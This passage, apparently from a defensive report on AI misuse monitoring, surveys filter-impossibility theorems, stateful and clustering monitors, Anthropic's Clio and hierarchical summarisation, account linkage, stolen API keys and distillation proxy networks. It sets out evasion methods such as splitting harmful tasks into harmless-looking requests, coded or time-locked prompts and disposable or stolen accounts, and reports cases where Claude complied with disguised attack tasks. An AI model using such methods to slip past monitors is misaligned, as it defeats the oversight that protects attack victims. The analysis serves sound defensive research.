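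The conclusion follows, but the third premise describes a filter that providers no longer have to use. The user usually has to tell the model which code to use, and an exchange classifier can read that instruction. Glukhov and colleagues say that the strict result does not cover filters that see both prompt and answer, and that they did not consider a model's internal activations. The argument also treats a text as harmful if it could be a coded message, which even a soup recipe could be. A real filter only needs to judge how likely that is.

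The first premise was doubtful in 2023, when GPT-4 would have struggled with the more demanding codes. Claude Opus 4's drop in accuracy under disguise suggests that codes still hindered a much later model. This protection will probably weaken as models improve.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit for filters that read the prompt. They use a time-lock puzzle, a way of locking a message that takes little time to set up and a long time to open. In the best-known version, opening the lock means squaring a number over and over, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the one before. The sender knows two secret prime numbers that provide a shortcut. Their main theorem has these premises:

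1. The filter runs much faster than the model.
2. Secure time-lock puzzles exist.
3. Harmless prompts vary enough for a locked message to pass as one of them.
4. The model recognises such a message, opens it and obeys it.
5. The filter can try out prompts on the model but can't see inside it while it runs.

The filter then has too little time to open the lock, so it can't tell the harmful prompt from a harmless one.

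The first premise is realistic, because a filter as large as the model would double the cost, and in Anthropic's tests a small Claude model guarded a much larger one. The fourth premise is unrealistic, at least for now. The theorem shows only that some model of this kind exists, and Ball and colleagues admit that the one they construct is contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses tend to become real. In 2016, for example, someone stole over $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum through a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

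Another theorem covers filters that see both the prompt and the answer, even filters more powerful than the model. This closes the gap in the argument from codes, but the proof needs a specially constructed definition of harm, under which a filter can tell whether an answer is harmful only by solving a puzzle that no efficient filter can solve. Ball and colleagues compare this to a complex business plan whose consequences are hard to foresee. The folder program is difficult for a different reason. Its text doesn't contain its purpose, so no amount of computing power could reveal it, though enough would eventually solve a puzzle.

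Neither theorem rules out detection by probes. The model that Ball and colleagues construct must unlock the hidden instruction before obeying it, so the instruction would presumably appear in the model's activations at that point. A trained probe might not recognise it, though.

The most practical of these arguments, from Glukhov and colleagues, is that a user can request the harmless parts of a harmful program in separate conversations and put them together afterwards, without codes or puzzles. This works if each part is acceptable on its own and the filter judges each part separately. An exchange classifier doesn't help, because the prompts are as harmless as the answers. The user must also know how the parts fit together, so the method is more useful to a competent programmer than to a beginner.

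An Iranian operator, whom Anthropic calls GTG-30006, used Claude to develop malware and phishing pages. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions, many of which looked like ordinary web development.

The last of the three conditions is the easiest for a provider to change. Glukhov and colleagues recommend that providers treat misuse as a security problem, limiting what each user can access and monitoring what each user does over time.

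## What do patterns across many requests reveal?

Some misuse is visible only when a provider looks at several requests together. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, just as honest applicants do. A stateful monitor, which judges each request together with earlier ones, might recognise such a scheme where a classifier that judges each request alone could not.

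Combining requests also helps statistically. A classifier that is usually wrong when it flags a single request can become very reliable over fifty, but only if its errors are independent.

### Why one flag proves little

Suppose, as an invented example, that one account in 10,000 is malicious and that all accounts send equally many requests. A classifier flags 60% of requests from malicious accounts and 1% of requests from ordinary ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged request came from a malicious account:

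P(malicious | flag) = P(flag | malicious) × P(malicious) / P(flag)

The vertical bar means "given", and P(flag) is the share of all requests that the classifier flags, from both kinds of account. With these numbers, the result is

(0.6 × 0.0001) / (0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.006

The classifier is 60 times as likely to flag a malicious request as an ordinary one, but ordinary accounts outnumber malicious ones by almost 10,000 to one, so a single flag is correct only about 0.6% of the time.

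In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson made the same kind of calculation for software that looks for intruders in a computer system's logs. The hypothetical site had a couple of dozen users and produced a million log entries a day, about 20 of which came from intrusions. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would have to limit false alarms to one in 100,000 harmless entries for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000 harmless entries, about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

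The detection rate matters much less. At the stricter false alarm rate, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% only reduces the share of correct alarms from about 66% to 58%. Axelsson also cites research on power stations and factories, which suggests that most operators would stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings were false.

### What fifty requests add

An attacker who is building something usually sends many requests, and each gives the classifier another chance to detect the misuse. In the invented example, the odds that an account is malicious start at 1 to 9,999. Each flag multiplies them by 0.60/0.01, or 60, as long as the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one request doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely. If the classifier flags an account's first two requests, the probability that the account is malicious is about 26%, and a third flag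 raises it to about 96%. An unflagged request lowers the odds, multiplying them by 0.40/0.99, or about 0.4.

Now suppose the provider investigates every account that collects at least ten flags in 50 requests. A malicious account collects 30 on average and almost always reaches ten. An ordinary account averages half a flag, and its chance of reaching ten is about 7 in 100 billion. Even with a billion ordinary accounts, the provider would probably investigate none of them by mistake.

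Ten flags, however, would be far too many for an ordinary account and far too few for a malicious one. Bayes' rule gives only about a 1% chance that such an account is malicious, but a provider that saw many of them should suspect a third kind of customer.

Security workers are likely to be flagged often, because testing software for weaknesses looks much like attacking it. Suppose that one account in 1,000 belongs to a security worker and that the classifier flags 40% of these workers' requests. They would average 20 flags in 50 requests, so nearly all of them would reach the ten that prompt an investigation. Among 10,000 accounts, the provider would now investigate one malicious account and ten security workers, so only about 9% of those accounts would be malicious.

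A threshold of 25 flags would raise that share to about half while missing roughly 6% of the malicious accounts. This works only because security workers in the example have a lower flag rate than attackers. If the classifier flagged 60% of both groups' requests, the share would stay at about 9% however many requests the provider counted. Pooling requests averages out random error but not systematic error, which recurs with every similar request.

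Real classifiers make systematic errors. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found in *Clio* that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged whole groups of harmless conversations. These included a group of requests for advice on job applications, a group about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and several groups of programming questions related to security or networking. Someone who writes networking software could therefore be wrongly flagged week after week.

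### A memory for each user

The simplest stateful monitor rereads a user's latest requests, but it can process fewer than 100 at a time, so it misses anything older. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested a monitor that scores every request and keeps each user's 30 most suspicious ones, however old they are. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the saved ones together and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the system refuses the user's later requests.

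The test used simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. Harmful users made requests that looked harmless individually but together built towards an answer that well-guarded models refuse to give. The other users' requests came from questions on similar subjects that models answer freely, so the monitor couldn't identify harmful users by subject alone.

Brown and colleagues report the results as an AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With access to the saved requests, a small classifier they had trained on such attacks improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, while Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, improved from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model may have been better at working out how the requests fitted together, but two models are not enough to establish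 that.

A provider can't work out from an AUC of 0.86 how many attackers it would catch at an acceptable false positive rate. The monitor also produced many more false alarms when harmful requests made up a smaller share of a user's history. Heavy users pose a related problem, because at a false positive rate of 1%, an ordinary user who sends 3,000 requests would have an average of 30 flagged by mistake, enough to fill all 30 places.

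### Grouping requests by meaning

A memory for each user works only if the provider can tell which requests come from the same person. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, instead group requests by what they are about, even if they come from different accounts. The system works in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
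2. The system turns the request and its conversation into an embedding and compares this with the average embedding of each existing group. The request joins the most similar group, or starts a new one if no group is similar enough.
3. Each group keeps its most suspicious requests and discards duplicates.
4. If the new request is suspicious in itself, or if its group has collected several moderately suspicious ones, a language model reads them together and decides whether to refuse the new request.

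Grouping requests means far fewer comparisons. If a million earlier requests formed 1,000 groups, the system would compare a new request with 1,000 group averages instead of a million requests. About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the ordinary monitor alone.

For the test, the researchers split tasks from computer security contests into harmless-looking parts and hid the parts among ordinary conversations. The stateful monitor and the ordinary one used the same language model.

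| Ordinary conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 | Stateful | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Stateful, more sensitive setting | 85% | 4.3% |
| 100 | Ordinary, more sensitive setting | 85% | 9.0% |

The stateful monitor did better in each comparison and caught campaigns up to about 30% earlier. The size of its advantage is less certain. The researchers tested the same 50 attack tasks five times against different ordinary traffic, so a gap of 11 percentage points amounts to only five or six tasks. They also counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, which would not necessarily stop the attacker.

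Even the lowest false positive rate in the table is high for a large provider. In a stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 ordinary ones, a monitor with a rate of 1.5% interrupts about 400 ordinary conversations. If only one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a stream with 272 harmful conversations would have roughly 40,000 such interruptions. Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's advantage narrowed as ordinary traffic grew, and the largest ratio of ordinary to harmful conversations they tested was 100 to one.

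The ordinary conversations came from collections of coding and web tasks, which probably included few from security workers. A monitor like this would be most likely to group together and wrongly flag harmless requests from these customers, so its false positive rate for them could be much higher.

The researchers then had six people attack the monitor for two months with full access to its scores and groups. The researchers found that ambiguous requests could stay in a group's memory too long and cause false alarms, so they changed how the monitor selects its evidence. The monitor also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, which it was not designed to do. In these attempts, people reused variants of the same approach under new user names. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but longer conversations gave it little extra help after the first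 few thousand tokens.

If an attacker sends a hundred variants of one request, the variants' embeddings will be close together, like those of the varied data-stealing programs that Claude wrote. A monitor that groups requests by meaning can therefore use them as evidence, even when every output is unique.

### Raising the alarm at the right time

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) tests both whether and when monitors raise the alarm. Its test cases are about 6,200 artificial transcripts of agents at work. In one part, a user splits a harmful task into three to thirteen requests within a single conversation, so this part tests memory within a conversation but not across accounts.

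For each harmful transcript, the researchers marked a window that begins when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the attacker's goal. In one example, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag on message 1 would interrupt work that was still harmless, and a flag on message 71 would be too late to stop the data theft.

They tested 17 monitor set-ups and chose thresholds that kept the false positive rate to at most 10%. Four of these set-ups, all using the same language model, gave the following results for split-up tasks:

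| What the monitor read | What it judged | Tasks flagged at any time | Tasks first flagged in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The agent's action | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation | The purpose of all the requests together | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation | The agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that a model picked out | The quotations | 93% | 50% |

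Reading the whole conversation clearly helped monitors find split-up tasks. Their timing scores were low almost entirely because they flagged tasks too early, often at steps that prepared for harm without causing any. An early flag is useful if it leads an investigator to look at the account, but more of a problem if it stops the agent, since many preparatory steps also occur in legitimate work. The timing scores are also somewhat generous, because the researchers chose the best thresholds after seeing the results. With thresholds fixed in advance, the scores fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

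Monitors that judged the agent's actions were also better at detecting a different threat, in which a harmful instruction reaches the agent through something it reads, such as an email. The monitor that judged the purpose of the requests was useless here because its false positive rate was at least 63% at every threshold. The monitor that read the same conversation but judged the agent's latest action caught 99.7% of these attacks within the 10% limit on false positives. Similarly, behavioural detection let antivirus makers recognise malware whose code they had never seen.

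The benchmark also contains transcripts in which the agent receives the same harmful requests but refuses them. On most of the models tested, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives because the agent did no harm. The monitors were apparently reacting to how the conversation sounded, a systematic error that averaging would not remove. But a provider looking for malicious customers might want to know about these cases, since the user asked for something harmful.

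One model wrote nearly all of the agents' messages and simulated the tools they used, so real misuse may look different. A false positive rate of 10% is also far too high for monitoring a large provider's traffic. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, only about one in a thousand alarms would be correct, even from the monitor that flagged 96% of split-up tasks.

### Summaries of conversations and users

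A provider can also look for patterns without specifying them in advance. Anthropic does this with Clio, the system that revealed the classifier errors involving networking and Dungeons & Dragons. A language model first summarises each conversation, for example what the user wanted done. Clio then turns the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones, and a model gives each group a title and description. Clio also arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad subjects and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

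Clio is cheap enough to use on a large scale. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known subjects, Clio's groups matched the correct category 94% of the time.

For general research, Clio protects privacy by discarding groups with too few accounts. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns this protection off and lets a small number of staff trace a group back to its accounts. Anthropic found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were automated and working together to produce spam, so Anthropic removed them. Tamkin and colleagues report that a search for matching text would have missed some of the abuse they found.

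Clio can find abuse that a classifier misses because each conversation looks harmless on its own. But it needs many similar conversations, so it can't find a single extreme case that a classifier might catch. Similar conversations can also come from unrelated people, so Anthropic investigates suspicious groups of conversations and doesn't automatically ban the accounts behind them.

Pooling can reveal a classifier's systematic errors, although it can't remove them. Tamkin and colleagues had a language model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the safety classifiers flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. Groups with many flags but low ratings suggested false positives, such as the programming questions, while those with few flags but high ratings suggested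 missed misuse, such as translations of sexually explicit text. This comparison can't reveal errors that the rating model shares with the classifiers.

Clio looks across many users, while hierarchical summarisation examines one user at a time. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic introduced the method after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024. When someone asks Claude to click a button on a website, that single click looks the same whether they are testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

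The method has two stages. First, a model summarizes each exchange, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens describing what the user wanted and what happened. Then a model reads up to hundreds of these summaries from the same user and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report rates the possible harm and points to particular exchanges so that a human reviewer can check them.

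A classifier's score measures only how suspicious an exchange is, so adding up scores would not reveal a click farm if every click scored close to zero. The summaries keep enough of the content for a model to detect the repetition. They can also reveal misuse that nobody listed in advance. For example, the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions did not mention them.

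Sumers and colleagues had staff compare summaries of single exchanges with the originals. Staff judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the exchange was harmful. The first stage therefore loses little of the information needed, but Anthropic has not published a detection rate for the method as a whole. Leaving aside people who were testing the system, the worst misuse it had found by February 2025 was a small amount of advertising spam. There may have been little serious misuse at the time, or the system may have missed it.

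### Which patterns mark a dangerous account?

The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity show which patterns go with serious attacks. Guru and colleagues matched each account's activity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact.

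The number of techniques an attacker used was only weakly correlated with their risk score (0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation. A typical account used 16 techniques. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. Before language models, an attacker who used many techniques had probably spent years learning them, but now a beginner can ask a model for all of them.

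The stage of the attack predicted risk better. Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare, for example by writing malware, so preparation did little to distinguish the dangerous attackers from the rest. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and Guru and colleagues found no other technique that predicted risk nearly as well. An attacker generally has to be inside somebody's network already to use a model this way.

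This result may be partly circular. The risk score includes impact, and an attacker who is moving through a victim's network has more impact almost by definition. Guru and colleagues checked for a similar problem by removing technical skill from the score, which hardly changed the ranking, but they don't report doing the same with impact.

Lateral movement also has limits as a warning sign. A monitor that detected it perfectly would have found only 6.5% of these accounts. The study included no legitimate customers, so it shows which attackers are the most dangerous but not how to tell attackers from legitimate customers. Companies hire security testers to move through their networks in the same way, and we can't tell from the study how many of them such a monitor would flag. Anthropic also says the signal is "already eroding" as more attackers use models inside networks.

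Anthropic expects the way attackers organise their work to be a more durable sign of misuse. The highest-risk attackers build software that moves the model from one stage of an attack to the next with little human help. One of them, a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, had the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts.

### Three campaigns that repeated themselves

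Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group called GTG-1002 used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The group's software divided the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate, and the operators claimed to work for security companies. As a result, Claude complied for long enough for the group to launch the campaign, but "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". Anthropic does not say how long detection took or which of its systems detected the attack.

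Some of the pattern was visible without reading any code. The group sent thousands of requests at its busiest, with several operations per second, far faster than a person could type. Much more data went into the model than came out, because Claude was sorting through stolen files. Neither sign would be enough alone to show misuse, because a company whose app has thousands of users can easily send several requests a second, and a law firm that uses a model to summarise documents also sends in far more text than it gets back. After the first detection, Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

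The Russian operation GTG-20006 is the closest case to the problem of unique output. Its agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. The code changed each time, but the cycle of checking and rebuilding stayed the same. The human operator mainly adjusted reusable sets of instructions that drove this work. Those instructions probably appeared in many requests, which would have given the provider a second recurring pattern.

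In its account of the case, Anthropic does not say what first exposed the operation. It may have been the repeated rebuilding, but it could equally have been a classifier, a tip from another company or a link to a known account. The case is good evidence that an operation can have a constant pattern even if its code keeps changing, but much weaker evidence that providers can find operations by looking for that pattern.

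A repeated pattern can be ambiguous, as it was with a third group, GTG-10007. Its Chinese-speaking operators had agents search for flaws in security products around the clock, and the agents made thousands of calls to a tool that translates compiled programs back into readable code. A security company doing authorised research could produce the same pattern. This group's work looked different because the group separately tried to break into government organisations using flaws in the same kinds of product. The research alone would have given little reason to suspect an attack.

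### The accounts nobody caught

All this field evidence comes from attackers whom a provider caught, and nobody knows how many it missed. The 832 accounts in the study would be 83% of the total if 1,000 accounts had misused Claude for cyberattacks during the year the study covers, but less than 1% if 100,000 had. Anthropic also banned more accounts than the study includes, so the report doesn't give the full number caught either.

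The selection can also distort what the caught accounts seem to have in common. Guru and colleagues included an account only if they had enough detail to identify its techniques, which probably favours people who used Claude heavily. A provider that looks for repeated activity will mostly catch attackers who repeat themselves, regardless of how other attackers behave.

Trends have the same problem. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of this rise, though they also saw more attackers asking for help with activity inside networks. Because the data include only accounts that were caught, it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from changes in what attackers did and how much from changes in the provider's detection.

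Laboratory tests can give a detection rate because the researchers know about every attack they put in, but real attackers may behave differently. A provider could partly address this by having testers run realistic attacks on its live service without telling the staff who monitor it. It could then publish how many of these attacks the staff caught and how many legitimate customers they flagged.

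## What can a provider learn from accounts, and when does that fail?

An attacker who asks for a different program every time still needs an account to reach the model, and the account's email address, payment method and network address can stay the same when the code changes. A provider can use these details to find related accounts and act against all of them at once. This works less well when accounts are easy to replace, and it identifies the wrong person when the attacker uses a stolen API key.

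### Signals that don't depend on the code

Providers have named many of the account signals they use, mostly in passing while describing a case:

- Sign-up details. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account whose registered email address had reportedly also sent phishing messages.
- Payment. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) mentions shared payment methods among accounts that it attributes to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.
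- Network and infrastructure. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers accounts that used infrastructure related to two known Chinese hacking groups.
- Timing. The DeepSeek accounts sent their traffic in a synchronised pattern. A different group of accounts, which OpenAI banned for social media deception, worked mostly during office hours in mainland China.
- Request metadata, meaning the information that accompanies a request besides its text. Anthropic used it to trace the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and to match other accounts to senior staff at Moonshot, another Chinese AI company.

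An account's email address and payment method exist before the model writes anything. The network address and time of a request describe how it arrived, regardless of its content. Using these details, a provider could link two accounts even if they never shared a line of code.

However, these signals only suggest that two accounts are connected, not that either is malicious. Colleagues at a company may share a payment card, and thousands of students may share a university's network. A provider usually needs a starting point, such as an account that a classifier has flagged or a tip from outside, before it can use these connections to find other accounts that may be malicious. OpenAI found one influence operation after a lead from Meta, and Anthropic found another after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner.

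Linking accounts can also recover evidence that an attacker has spread across them. The invented classifier flags 60% of malicious requests and 1% of ordinary ones, so if an attacker sends 50 malicious requests from one account, that account gets about 30 flags. If the attacker instead sends one request from each of 50 accounts, about 30 accounts get one flag each, and each looks like the many ordinary accounts that the classifier has flagged by mistake. A provider that discovers the same payment card behind all 50 accounts can count those 30 or so flags together.

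A provider can act against an account for breaking account rules even when the text doesn't settle whether it is misuse. Anthropic's biology classifier was not meant to stop the researcher who designed venom toxins, but Anthropic banned the account in May 2026 because the researcher was evading its restrictions on which countries can use Claude. Most of the accounts in the dating-app fraud belonged to proxy networks, which are services that pass other people's requests through their own accounts. Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often disrupt such accounts.

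Neither measure required Anthropic to establish what the customer intended. That makes them easier to apply, but it also means the country rule would have missed a toxin researcher doing the same work in a permitted country. The rule also catches people who have done nothing wrong other than live in a restricted country.

### Banning accounts and sharing what they reveal

The usual response is to ban the account, though some providers warn the customer first. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit over stolen access, describes the procedure for Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. Software flags suspicious content and patterns, and Microsoft's staff may review them. If the staff confirm enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who normally gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft can cut off the customer's access if the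 abuse is severe or repeated. A warning makes sense for a company with one abusive user among thousands, but it also alerts a customer who is the abuser.

Banned customers often try to return. OpenAI banned accounts connected to a marketing company in the Philippines that had produced political comments in bulk, and believes the same people tried several times to get back in. An Iranian operation that OpenAI had disrupted in August 2024 came back, and its operators took more care to keep their different lines of work separate. OpenAI recognised both groups. A provider can therefore check new accounts against what it knows about banned ones, but we only hear about the returning customers it recognises.

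The most relevant malware case is ScopeCreep, a password-stealing program for Windows that its developer hid in a tool for video gamers. The developer, a Russian speaker, signed up with temporary email addresses and used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement. No account had enough history to show a pattern. OpenAI still detected the activity through its "scaled cyber abuse detection process" and banned all the accounts it linked to the program. It also worked with the hosting site to remove the program.

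OpenAI does not say how it connected the accounts. The conversations all concerned the same program, and the developer pasted in code and error messages that let OpenAI see something of the attacker's control servers. OpenAI may therefore have used the content to link the accounts, even though the sign-up details were meant to hide the connection. If so, ScopeCreep is better evidence for grouping requests by subject than for using account signals.

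A ban also protects only the provider that imposes it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that an attacker may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud companies and authorities. After the dating-app case, it gave the relevant details to the providers whose models the studio had used for other jobs.

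Account details are useful for providers to share because an email address or a server's address can be the same at every provider, while two models would write different code even for the same request. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reports that connecting accounts and behaviour has sometimes exposed links between apparently unrelated activity on different platforms. There seem to be no public figures on how many accounts providers find this way, so it's hard to judge how much sharing helps.

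### Thousands of accounts with one customer behind them

The best public figures on linking accounts come from attempts to copy Claude, not from malware. These attempts used distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic forbids others from doing it with Claude. Anthropic also doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so Chinese AI companies went through proxy networks, which created accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards.

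In February 2026, Anthropic attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges to three companies. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic's September report covers further campaigns. The last column of this table gives the average number of exchanges per account per day.

| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude | Average per account per day |
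|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 3,500 | nearly 3 million on the busiest day | about 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | about 770,000 in ten days | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | more than 1,500 | more than 400,000 in 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | almost 300,000 in ten days | about 6 |

Moonshot's accounts show why a limit on each account's use isn't enough. Six requests a day is fewer than many individuals send. Their content didn't stand out either, because the requests came from Moonshot's customers, who believed they were using its Kimi model. Moonshot passed the requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept some of the exchanges to train its models. Anthropic had little reason to notice any one of the 5,380 accounts unless it could connect that account to the others. Anthropic says it looks for irregular activity and uses metadata to find proxy accounts, but it doesn't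 say which signal exposed these.

Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000, with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections through home internet addresses. Anthropic linked these accounts and banned them together, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second pool. The ban seems to have delayed Alibaba only briefly. Either Anthropic had not yet connected the second pool to the first, or nothing in the second pool's activity linked the two.

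Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against all of it, instead of banning proxy accounts one at a time. It can also require customers to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, though these checks also burden honest customers. By February it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploited most.

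Attribution is harder when several customers share a proxy network. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A shared card or network address may therefore point to the reseller but not to the customer who sent a particular request.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that three US security agencies made the same general accusation in an advisory that week. The advisory supports the claim that such campaigns exist, but not Anthropic's count of accounts.

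The bigger problem is that the lesson may not carry over to malware. Copying a model takes a huge number of answers, and a network that carries millions of exchanges leaves many traces. Hortea and colleagues needed only 1,536 calls to produce 200 varied programs. At their peak, Alibaba's accounts made that many calls in less than a minute. The campaigns show that a provider can link thousands of heavily used accounts that serve one customer, but they are much weaker evidence that it could link five accounts that a malware author uses for an afternoon.

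### When the account belongs to someone else

A stolen key defeats account signals in a different way. Everything the provider knows about the account, including the company's name, payment card and years of harmless use, may be accurate, but it describes the victim. According to Anthropic, a thief gains something to sell, computing power at the owner's expense, and cover, because the activity appears to be the owner's.

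The politically motivated attacker who relied on stolen keys for a month was one French-speaking person working against European political parties, media and think tanks. This person targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. In another case, affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding money, took a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others.

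These figures of three or four weeks measure how long the attackers used the stolen keys, so they don't show how long Anthropic took to become suspicious. Some of that time may have come after the first detection, since an investigation can take days, as it did with GTG-1002. The month also covers a whole campaign in which the attacker switched between keys, so any single key may have lasted less than a month.

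The three-week figure is more informative because it concerns one key. Neither the owner nor Anthropic stopped the key's misuse for about three weeks, though either may have noticed it sooner. But this is only one case, and Anthropic chose its cases for being notable, which probably favours long campaigns. Many stolen keys may stop working within hours.

Even quick detection might be too slow for some victims. In one ShinyHunters intrusion, the attackers went from a stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider that revoked a stolen key after a day would have protected later victims but not this company.

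The owner's traffic can also hide the thief's. Suppose the owner sends 50,000 requests a month and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them. The account then averages 500 flags a month, and chance typically moves that total up or down by about 22. If a thief adds 50 requests and the classifier flags 30 of them, the expected total rises to 530, an increase that could easily be due to chance. On a new account, 30 flags in 50 requests would stand out.

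This protection shrinks as the thief sends more malicious requests. With 5,000 instead of 50, the total would rise to about 3,500, which is too high to mistake for chance. A provider can also try the reverse of linkage and separate the two users of the key, for example if their requests arrive from different networks or concern unrelated subjects.

Revoking a stolen key cuts off the thief immediately, but it also stops the owner's software from working until it has a new key. The thief may soon have the new key too. Anthropic describes criminals who infect the owner's computer with a program that keeps sending them new login details. All the thefts in these cases took place on customers' systems, not Anthropic's, which limits what Anthropic can do to prevent them.

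Brokers also sell stolen keys to resellers, who use each one until it runs out and then switch to another. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model, and stole their Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers. The person named on an account may therefore be several transactions away from the person typing the requests.

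### How Microsoft pursued Storm-2139

Microsoft's case against a network it calls Storm-2139 shows how a provider can respond when revoking keys is not enough. The network's customers wanted sexualised images of celebrities, but they could have used the same access to produce malware.

In July 2024, Microsoft learned that someone was using a customer's stolen key to make such images. Its staff revoked the key, and soon more stolen keys appeared on an anonymous message board. The complaint alleges that the thieves had systematically taken keys from several customers and used them to generate thousands of harmful images.

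Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators (who built the tools), providers (who adapted them and sold access), and users. According to the complaint, users' requests passed through a server the network ran and reached Microsoft with a stolen key attached. Microsoft's account records therefore identified the key's owner rather than the user who wanted the image.

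The network could easily replace keys, so Microsoft went after the network's website and members. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a US court, which allowed it to seize a website the network depended on. When the court papers became public in January, members started blaming each other, and some sent tips to Microsoft's lawyers. By late February Microsoft had named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Much of this evidence came from the lawsuit and the reaction to it, and Microsoft could not have found it in its customers' accounts.

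The complaint also mentions three users who used stolen access but don't appear to have made anything Microsoft prohibits. Only the stolen key made their use illegitimate, and an output classifier could not have detected that.

Microsoft treats the infighting as proof that legal action disrupts such networks and deters their members. The disruption seems real, but Microsoft gives no figures for misuse before and after it seized the website, so the size of the effect is unknown. The response was also expensive and slow, with about five months between the discovery and the lawsuit. Few resellers are likely to be worth that effort.

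Microsoft alleges that the network's tools also worked with several other companies' AI services, and that one defendant had what appeared to be stolen Google keys. If so, revoking every Microsoft key would not have cut off the network's access to those other services.

### Why cheap identities weaken the defence

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) described the general problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers cooperate without anyone in charge. Such a network might store a file on several computers in case one of them is dishonest. This precaution fails if one dishonest computer has joined under several names, which Douceur calls a Sybil attack.

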